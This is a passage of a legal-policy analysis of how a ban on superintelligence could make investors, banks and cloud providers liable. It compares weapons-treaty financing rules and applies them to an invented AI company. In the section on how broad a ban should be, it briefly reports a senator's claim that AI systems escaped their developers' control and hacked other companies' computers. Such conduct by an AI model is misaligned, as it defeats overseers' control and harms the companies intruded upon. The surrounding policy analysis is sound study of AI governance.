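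| List of forbidden recipients | Banks can check a name in seconds | Someone must keep the list up to date, and it cuts off money for a company's lawful work |

A ban that doesn't mention financing would have very different effects as a treaty than as a criminal statute. General rules on accomplices, such as section 2, apply alongside a criminal statute, while a treaty is supplemented only by the general law of state responsibility. That law probably wouldn't cover a government that financed a private developer in a country outside the ban.

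A general assistance clause suits negotiators who want a quick agreement, since most states have already accepted one in a weapons treaty. But it would leave unclear whether financing counts as assistance. After 18 years, the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions still had not agreed on whether investment counts, and an AI ban would have far more investors arguing that it does not.

An explicit ban on financing is the best foundation for an AI ban, provided that its drafters settle three details. They should treat computing power supplied in exchange for shares as financing, because the ICJ's interpretation of "funds" would probably leave it out. They should also decide whether buying existing shares counts, and what a funder has to know. A workable version might forbid providing money or computing power while knowing that the recipient will use at least some of it for prohibited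 training. That would cover the board member, the lender of earmarked funds, and the bank that knows and doesn't care, but not people who trade shares on an exchange.

Banks would still have trouble finding out whether a training run was legal, and a published list of companies caught breaking the ban could help. If inspectors caught a company training a banned model, the government could list it, and from then on nobody could claim ignorance. The government could still license payments for the company's lawful work, as it often does under economic sanctions. Funding a banned run should be an offence whether or not the company is listed. If the ban covered only listed companies, a developer could move its work to a new company and raise money until officials noticed. And if the government never published a list, as happened in Belgium, the ban might be unenforceable.

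Licensing could help funders check whether a developer is allowed to build advanced AI. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would eventually need charters, and a lender could ask to see one before paying. A charter would show only that the company may build advanced AI, not that every project it runs is legal. MIRI's online draft treaty requires approval for each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. That approval would be more informative than a charter, but a lender might not be able to verify it, because the treaty agency would keep information about declared runs secret unless it found a violation. A developer might also have no approval to show, because if the agency did not respond within 30 days, it would be treated as consenting unless it had asked for more time. Requiring the agency to issue a certificate that developers could show to funders would be a small change to the draft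 and would solve both problems.

### Money paid before a ban

The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for something that was legal when they did it. Congress therefore could not punish investors for putting about $91.6 billion into Anthropic through its November 2026 public offering, even if the company spent the money on a banned training run years later. Similarly, under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally does not apply to acts that a state completed before the treaty bound it.

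Funders would have to stop making payments once the ban took effect, even under a contract signed earlier. If a bank had promised a developer $1 billion in ten equal instalments and had paid four, it could not pay the remaining $600 million. Courts generally excuse people from performing a contract when a new law makes performance illegal, so the developer probably could not sue for the money.

A legislature can also ban people from keeping something they bought legally. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), after Georgia outlawed the possession of alcohol and a sheriff seized a private stock of liquor that a man had acquired before the ban. The law punished keeping the liquor after the ban rather than having bought it. Congress could similarly order investors to sell their shares in a developer. A ban on funding alone would not require them to sell, because a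 shareholder who keeps old shares is not paying anyone.

An assistance clause might require a state fund to sell its shares in AI developers. Under the reasoning that Norway's advisers applied to its shares in a landmine producer in 2002, a fund that still held such shares on the day the ban took effect could immediately breach the clause, unless the treaty gave it time to sell.

Existing laws offer several models for handling investments and loans made before a ban. The American rule on Chinese AI lets investors keep what they already own, Ireland requires public bodies to sell in an orderly way, and Belgium requires lenders to end contracts as far as the terms allow. MIRI's online draft would give governments 120 days to move large chip clusters into monitored facilities, but a large fund might need longer to sell its shares without pushing down the price. A deadline for selling also does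 not stop the training, since buyers take the sellers' place and the developer keeps the money. Drafters could reasonably ban new funding at once and allow a year or more for the sale of existing shares.

Investors would probably demand compensation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to traders it had banned from selling Native American artefacts containing eagle feathers, even though they had owned the artefacts before the ban. Those traders could keep the artefacts, but shareholders in a company that the government dissolved would be left with much less. They would therefore have a stronger claim, unless the dissolution was a penalty for the company's own crime.

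### How broad a ban should be

Most critics of the American bill object to how much AI it would ban, not to its effect on investors. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone.

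Reason raises a more legal objection, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they had done. It argues that a law presented as a ban on superintelligence would outlaw much of the existing industry, because the sponsors say today's leading models already have some of the listed traits.

Supporters reply that waiting for proof of harm would mean acting too late. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent cases in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and hacked into other companies' computers. It also cites promises that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each made to stop or pause development if their systems outpaced their safeguards. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind,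 who told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that theirs would give up some benefits of AI. They think superintelligence is an exception because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. If that estimate is roughly right, it is a good reason to ban dangerous work before it causes a disaster, but it doesn't show that every trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is dangerous enough to ban.

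The breadth of the American bill is harder to justify for funders than for developers. A developer can test its own model for a listed trait, but an investor usually has to rely on what the developer discloses. Because the bill describes the banned systems vaguely and applies a recklessness standard, a cautious pension fund might avoid all AI companies, even those doing permitted work. The bill's sponsors could keep the recklessness standard for developers and require actual knowledge for everyone else. Some investors who chose not to ask questions would then escape liability, unless the bill also required large investors to make reasonable checks, as the US Treasury already does for investments in Chinese AI.

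## The cases compared and applied to six funders of an AI company

The table compares nine sets of rules under which a funder, or the funder's government, might be responsible for what the money pays for.

| Rules | Principal act | Who is bound | What the funder must know or intend | Is general corporate finance covered? | Has anyone been held liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties on cluster munitions and landmines | Making, keeping or using the weapons | States parties | Not stated, and governments disagree | Disputed | No |
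| National laws against investing in banned weapons | Making the weapons | Everyone, financial institutions or public bodies, depending on the country | Ranges from nothing (Netherlands) to strict intent (Switzerland) | Yes in Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, with exceptions; apparently not in Switzerland | Nobody on record |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Making or keeping nuclear weapons | States parties | Disputed; awareness, according to the ICRC | Probably only if it contributes significantly | No |
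| General law of state responsibility | Another state's unlawful act, or a state's own failure to prevent harm | All states | At least knowledge for complicity; less for a duty to prevent | Rarely | Serbia, for failing to prevent genocide |
| Complicity of banks and suppliers | A client's crimes or abuses | People and companies | Purpose, knowledge or carelessness, depending on the court | Sometimes | Flick; BNP Paribas, with an appeal pending |
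| Terrorist financing | The payment itself | People and companies | Intent or knowledge that some of the money will pay for terrorism | Yes, if the payer knows that | Lafarge, with an appeal pending |
| US rule on Chinese AI | None; the company's work is legal | Americans and American companies | Knowledge, including what a diligent inquiry would reveal | Private shares, but not ordinary loans or listed shares | Amidi, for not reporting an investment |
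| Suits against backers of OpenAI and Character.AI | Breach of trust; selling a defective product | People and companies | Actual knowledge | Undecided | No |
| Proposed bans on superintelligence | Building superintelligence, or very large training runs | States or everyone, depending on the proposal | Reportedly recklessness in the American bill; not stated in MIRI's draft | Unclear | Not in force |

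All nine cases depend on a rule that either forbids an act or names a company that may not receive money. Without such a rule, people are allowed to fund work that others consider dangerous. No such rule covers most funding of frontier AI today.

The funders who lost their cases had dealt with the recipient directly or controlled the fund that did. Flick gave money to the SS, BNP Paribas was the Sudanese government's bank, and Lafarge paid armed groups to keep a factory open. No court or regulator appears to have punished anyone merely for owning listed shares. The strongest authority against such shareholders is the 2002 opinion of Norway's legal advisers, which concerned a state's own holding.

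None of the findings of liability was based on a disarmament treaty. A ban on superintelligence that only copied a weapons treaty's assistance clause might therefore go for decades without a ruling on investors.

The rules differ most over general corporate finance. If a law names a forbidden recipient, as Belgium's does, it covers any financing of that company. If it names only a forbidden act, lawyers have to argue about whether a particular loan helped with it. Terrorist financing law also names an act, but it avoids most of that argument because the payer only has to know that some of the money will go to violence.

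They also differ over what the funder must know or intend. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) may soon have another chance to clarify this for states. In September 2026 it heard Germany's preliminary objections to a case that Nicaragua brought over German support for Israel, according to the United Nations (2026). If the Court rejects the objections, it may have to decide when a government's support makes that government responsible for what the recipient does.

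### Six funders of one banned run

In this invented example, every country has joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty copies the assistance clause of the Convention on Cluster Munitions and that convention's Article 9 duty to stop prohibited acts by people and companies under a state's jurisdiction. Each country has made it a crime to carry out a banned run or to assist one.

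An AI company has a budget of $20 billion for the year. It secretly spends $2 billion on a banned run and the other $18 billion on lawful work, such as running its existing models for customers. Its money comes from the following sources:

- A venture fund pays $500 million for new shares, under a contract that reserves the money for the run.
- Twenty banks together lend $5 billion for general purposes.
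- The company sells $6 billion of new shares to the public, including $10,000 to one private investor.
- A cloud company supplies $1 billion of computing in return for shares, on machines it has set up for the run.
- Customers pay the remaining $7.5 billion.

An index fund and a state pension fund also each buy $300 million of shares on the exchange. They buy from other investors, so none of their money reaches the company.

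The venture fund, the banks and the cloud company have read the AI company's confidential plans and know about the run. The private investor and the index fund do not know about it. The pension fund's managers heard a rumour, asked the AI company about it, received an evasive answer and bought the shares anyway.

The third test in the next table is a law against financing companies that carry out banned runs. For that test alone, we assume the government has already put the company on a public list because of an earlier run. Otherwise the law would be little use against a company's first secret run, since officials wouldn't know to list it.

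| Funder | Purpose standard | Knowledge standard | Ban on financing the company | Is the funder's state responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Liable | Liable | Illegal | Only if it did too little to prevent the payment |
| Banks | Probably not liable | Disputed, because the loan is general | Illegal | Only if the treaty covers general loans and the state did too little |
| Buyer of new shares | Not liable | Not liable | Illegal if the law binds individuals | Very unlikely |
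| Index fund | Not liable | Not liable | Usually exempt | Very unlikely |
| Cloud company | Probably liable | Liable | Illegal if the law binds more than financial institutions | Only if it did too little to prevent the deal |
| State pension fund | Not liable | Probably not liable | Illegal | Possibly, for its own purchase |

The venture fund is liable under a purpose standard, even if it hopes the model will help cure diseases, because the treaty bans the run whatever the model is for and the fund wanted the run to take place. Talisman's shareholders, by contrast, could have earned their oil revenue without any attacks on villages.

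The cloud company also wants a return, but it set up its machines for this run, which is good evidence that it meant the run to happen. Its defence would be much better if it had rented out standard machines and the AI company had used them for the run without telling it.

Whether an investment law covers the cloud company depends on how the law defines financing and whom it binds. Belgium's definition includes acquiring a listed company's securities for one's own account, so it would probably cover shares received in exchange for computing. The Dutch rule binds only financial institutions, so it would not apply to a cloud company.

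### A tenth of the loan

The banks are the hardest case. The company spends a tenth of its budget on the run, so the simplest method is to attribute a tenth of the loan to it:

$2 billion ÷ $20 billion × $5 billion = $500 million

By this measure, the twenty banks together contributed as much to the run as the venture fund did. If each bank lent $250 million, each contributed $25 million.

However, this method treats every dollar in the budget as equally likely to have paid for the run. In fact, the venture fund's $500 million and the cloud company's $1 billion of computing went entirely to the run. Only the last $500 million came from the company's other funds, which totalled $18.5 billion. A tenth is therefore too much, and the loan's share becomes:

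$0.5 billion ÷ $18.5 billion × $5 billion = about $135 million

A third method is to ask what the company would have done without the loan. It might have cut $5 billion of lawful spending and gone ahead with the run, in which case the loan made no difference, or it might have cancelled the run, in which case the loan made all of it possible. Depending on the method, the banks' contribution could be from zero to $2 billion.

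A bank deciding whether to lend could not do any of these calculations reliably, because it would depend on figures from a company with good reason to hide them. Many legislators avoid this problem by asking only whether the company does the banned work. That question is much easier to answer, but the resulting law also cuts off money for the company's lawful work, which in this example is nine times as large as the banned run.

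Belgium and the Netherlands try to limit that drawback by exempting loans for specific unrelated projects. Under such an exemption, the banks could lend the same $5 billion for data centres that serve the company's customers. The company would still have $15 billion from other sources, more than seven times the cost of the run.

Exempting companies that earn little of their revenue from banned work would suit AI even less than it suits weapons. An arms company earns revenue by selling bombs, but a developer earns nothing from a model until the model is trained. A law that exempted companies earning less than 5 per cent of revenue from banned models would therefore exempt this company throughout the training run. A threshold based on spending would cover the company, since the run takes 10 per cent of its budget, but only if investigators could see the accounts.

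Under an ordinary law on complicity, the case against the banks is fairly strong if knowledge is enough, because they had read the plans and supplied a quarter of the company's money. A judge who followed Scheindlin's reasoning in the apartheid litigation would still dismiss the case, on the ground that a general loan is too far removed from the run.

In its case against Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that help be "specifically directed" to the crimes. That test would also have helped the banks, because a general loan rarely meets it. The tribunal later rejected the requirement, as Graf recounts.

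The banks might also point to a clause in the loan agreement that forbids spending the money on banned training. That clause would be good evidence for a bank that did not know about the run, but not for these banks, which did. Graf similarly argues that attaching conditions to foreign aid does not automatically excuse a donor government that knows the recipient is using the money unlawfully.

### The shareholders

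The private investor's $10,000 did reach the company. A tenth of it is $1,000, or one two-millionth of the cost of the run. But 600,000 investors each investing $10,000 would supply the whole $6 billion offering, and a tenth of that is $600 million, more than the venture fund paid. Graf opposes a minimum sum partly because investments that are each too small to count may be significant in total.

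Graf is right about the total, but no single buyer is a sensible target for prosecutors. The banks that arrange the offering would be a better target because they handle the full $6 billion and examine the company's business before selling its shares. A law requiring them to check for banned training would cover all of that money without threatening 600,000 savers with prosecution.

The index fund's defences are that it knew nothing about the run and that its money went to other shareholders. Graf accepts that someone who puts savings into an index fund cannot be expected to know every company in it, but thinks the institutions that sell such funds should have to check them for producers of banned weapons. A large fund manager could easily check for the AI company once the government had listed it.

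Under the Dutch rule, the index fund's position would depend on how much of the index consists of companies on the list. If this company and another listed company each made up 3 per cent of the index, they would exceed the 5 per cent limit together but not separately. The decree appears to add their percentages together, but the Dutch regulator's summary, AFM's *Ban on investment in cluster munitions*, refers to "individual companies" that account for less than 5 per cent, which could mean that each has its own limit. The difference hardly matters for small makers of arms, but for AI it could determine whether ordinary index funds were legal.

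The pension fund bought the same number of shares at the same price, but its purchase may count as an act of the state. It clearly does if a finance ministry or central bank runs the fund. If the fund is a separate legal body, a court would have to look at who controls its decisions.

The purchase could breach the assistance clause under the reasoning of Norway's advisers in 2002, even though the company received no money. It probably would not under the ICRC's test of a significant contribution, because buying $300 million of existing shares does little to help a training run. The ICRC's test is better here because the Norwegian opinion relied partly on the words "in any way", which appear in neither the invented treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

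If the state had a duty to assess its investments in advance, it still could not easily justify buying the shares after the company had avoided its question. Graf suggests that governments could make such assessments, as the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires them to do before allowing weapons exports. Graf also argues that a state should not be able to excuse an investment by saying that it only wanted a profit, since every investor could say the same.

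If the state breached the treaty, it would have to end the breach, promise not to repeat it and repair any injury it had caused. Selling the shares would end the breach but would not stop the run.

The private funders' cases depend on whether their governments did enough to stop them. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Treaty obligations* argues that a state may not "authorize" private investment in making cluster munitions, but a government can leave investment unregulated without authorizing it. The duty copied from Article 9 would be more useful because it requires governments to act. The ICJ's 2024 opinion on the Palestinian territory contains a similar duty for investment there, and the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) has described it as guidance on how states should interpret their obligations.

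Countries that join an AI ban might nevertheless leave investors out of their laws. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *National implementation measures* lists 64 member states whose laws include criminal penalties, but only 12 that ban investment. If members of an AI ban did the same, a venture fund could often avoid a law specifically banning investment by moving to another member country, although it might still be guilty there of assisting the run.

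### The same funders with no ban, or with a partial one

No ban exists today, so if the company and its funders were American, all six could legally supply the same money or computing for the same training run. Nobody would have to decide whether the loan was assistance, because training the model would not be a legal wrong.

The funders could still face lawsuits if the company committed an ordinary wrong, such as selling a dangerous product. The cloud company would face the most risk because it works closely with the developer, as Google did with Character.AI. A foreign government might also bring a claim against the United States based on the ICJ's climate opinion, though no court has applied that reasoning to AI.

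The result would be different if the company were Chinese and the funders American. The US rule could then stop the venture fund and the cloud company from investing, at least if the shares they bought were not publicly traded or came with special rights. It would not cover the banks' ordinary loan or the other three funders' purchases of publicly traded shares.

If only some countries joined a ban, the result would be more complicated. The next table assumes that those countries have no separate law against financing AI companies.

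| Funder | Only the funder's country has joined | Only the company's country has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Illegal if the law covers help with runs abroad | Possibly an accomplice in the company's country |
| Banks | Disputed, on the same condition | Disputed in the company's country |
| Buyer of new shares | Lawful | Lawful |
| Index fund | Lawful | Lawful |
| Cloud company | Illegal if the law covers help with runs abroad | Possibly an accomplice in the company's country |
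| State pension fund | Its state might breach the treaty | Its state has no duty under the treaty |

The condition about runs abroad matters because ordinary criminal complicity, unlike a treaty's assistance clause, requires the assisted act to be a crime. If the company trained its model lawfully in a country outside the ban, a court in the venture fund's country might find there was no crime to assist. Legislators would need to make it an offence to help with any run that the treaty bans, wherever it takes place.

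If the company's country had joined but the venture fund's had not, prosecutors in the company's country could charge the fund with helping to commit a crime there. They might not be able to bring the fund's managers to trial, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries.

A partial ban could also fail to stop the run even if every funder in the member countries obeyed it. Suppose banks in those countries supplied $3 billion of the loan and then withdrew. The AI company would still have $17 billion, and could cut its other work if the run was important enough. Losing the cloud company's machines would be more serious, because the AI company might not find replacements quickly.

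### How far AI resembles a banned weapon

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence often use arms control as a model. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its provisions as "grounded in historical precedent". The comparison is useful for funders because governments have argued for years about the same kinds of loans and shares, but AI differs from weapons in ways that affect the result.

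The most obvious difference is that AI has many lawful uses. A cluster bomb is only a weapon, while a model from a banned training run might write software or find new medicines. This objection is partly answered by existing weapons treaties, which already deal with companies with ordinary business and materials with ordinary uses. Lockheed Martin made aircraft as well as cluster munitions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows factories to use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes.

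That reply is enough to justify banning the run while leaving the company's other work alone. But the invented treaty bans the run even if the developer wants only medicines from it. This makes the funders' liability clearer, because nobody has to predict how people will use the model. It also means that the ban has a drawback that the ban on cluster munitions did not, since patients may lose a treatment that the model would have found. Governments would need strong evidence of danger to justify risking that loss, and they would have good reason to let funders keep paying for permitted AI.

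The amount of money involved also differs. PAX found $8.77 billion of investment in all known producers of cluster munitions in 2018. Anthropic received more than ten times as much from its public offering in November 2026. Excluding a few arms makers costs a pension fund very little, but its returns could change noticeably if it excluded the largest AI developers. Norway suspended its ethical exclusions when they threatened its holdings in large technology companies, and other governments might do the same.

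On the other hand, withholding money could restrain AI developers more than it could arms makers, because a company that needs billions of dollars of new capital every year can't ignore investors for long.

This argument works only for very large runs. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second does 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.4 million, which is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the budget of the company in the example. At that price, the company's $2 billion would buy a run more than a thousand times as large as the limit. Restrictions on finance might stop the larger run, but stopping the smaller one would require controls on chips.

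Critics can also object that superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone. The harm from cluster munitions is well documented. Graf cites records of 21,764 casualties since the 1960s and estimates of 56,000 to 76,000. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, reports new casualties in nine countries in 2025. By contrast, the case for banning superintelligence rests on predictions that many experts dispute.

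However, the law sometimes prohibits conduct that has not yet caused harm. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had used them in battle, and a person can be guilty of financing terrorism even if no attack takes place. The lack of past harm is therefore relevant to whether superintelligence should be banned. Once a ban existed, knowingly paying for a prohibited run would be just as illegal even if the model had not hurt anyone.

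The absence of victims would still affect how well the ban worked. Many investors avoid cluster munitions voluntarily because they do not want a connection with dead and injured civilians. They might be less reluctant to fund a profitable technology whose dangers are still a forecast. Without victims to sue the funders, enforcement would also depend on governments.

The last difference is that outsiders can rarely see the forbidden act. Cluster munitions leave fragments where they land, and their manufacturers need buyers. A banned training run can use the same chips and buildings as lawful work, and the developer can keep the finished model secret. Most investors could honestly say they did not know about the run, so a knowledge standard would protect more of them than it does in the arms industry.

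Scher and colleagues would deal with secrecy by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. That should work well for the run in the example, which would occupy 100,000 chips for more than a year at $2 per chip-hour. It would work less well for a run just above the limit, which the same chips could finish in about seven hours.

Even good inspections would not help investors unless inspectors published their findings. Of the six funders, only the cloud company could see signs of the run for itself, because it operates some of the machines. Lawmakers could therefore reasonably require more checks from companies that supply computing than from banks, and very few from people who buy shares on an exchange.
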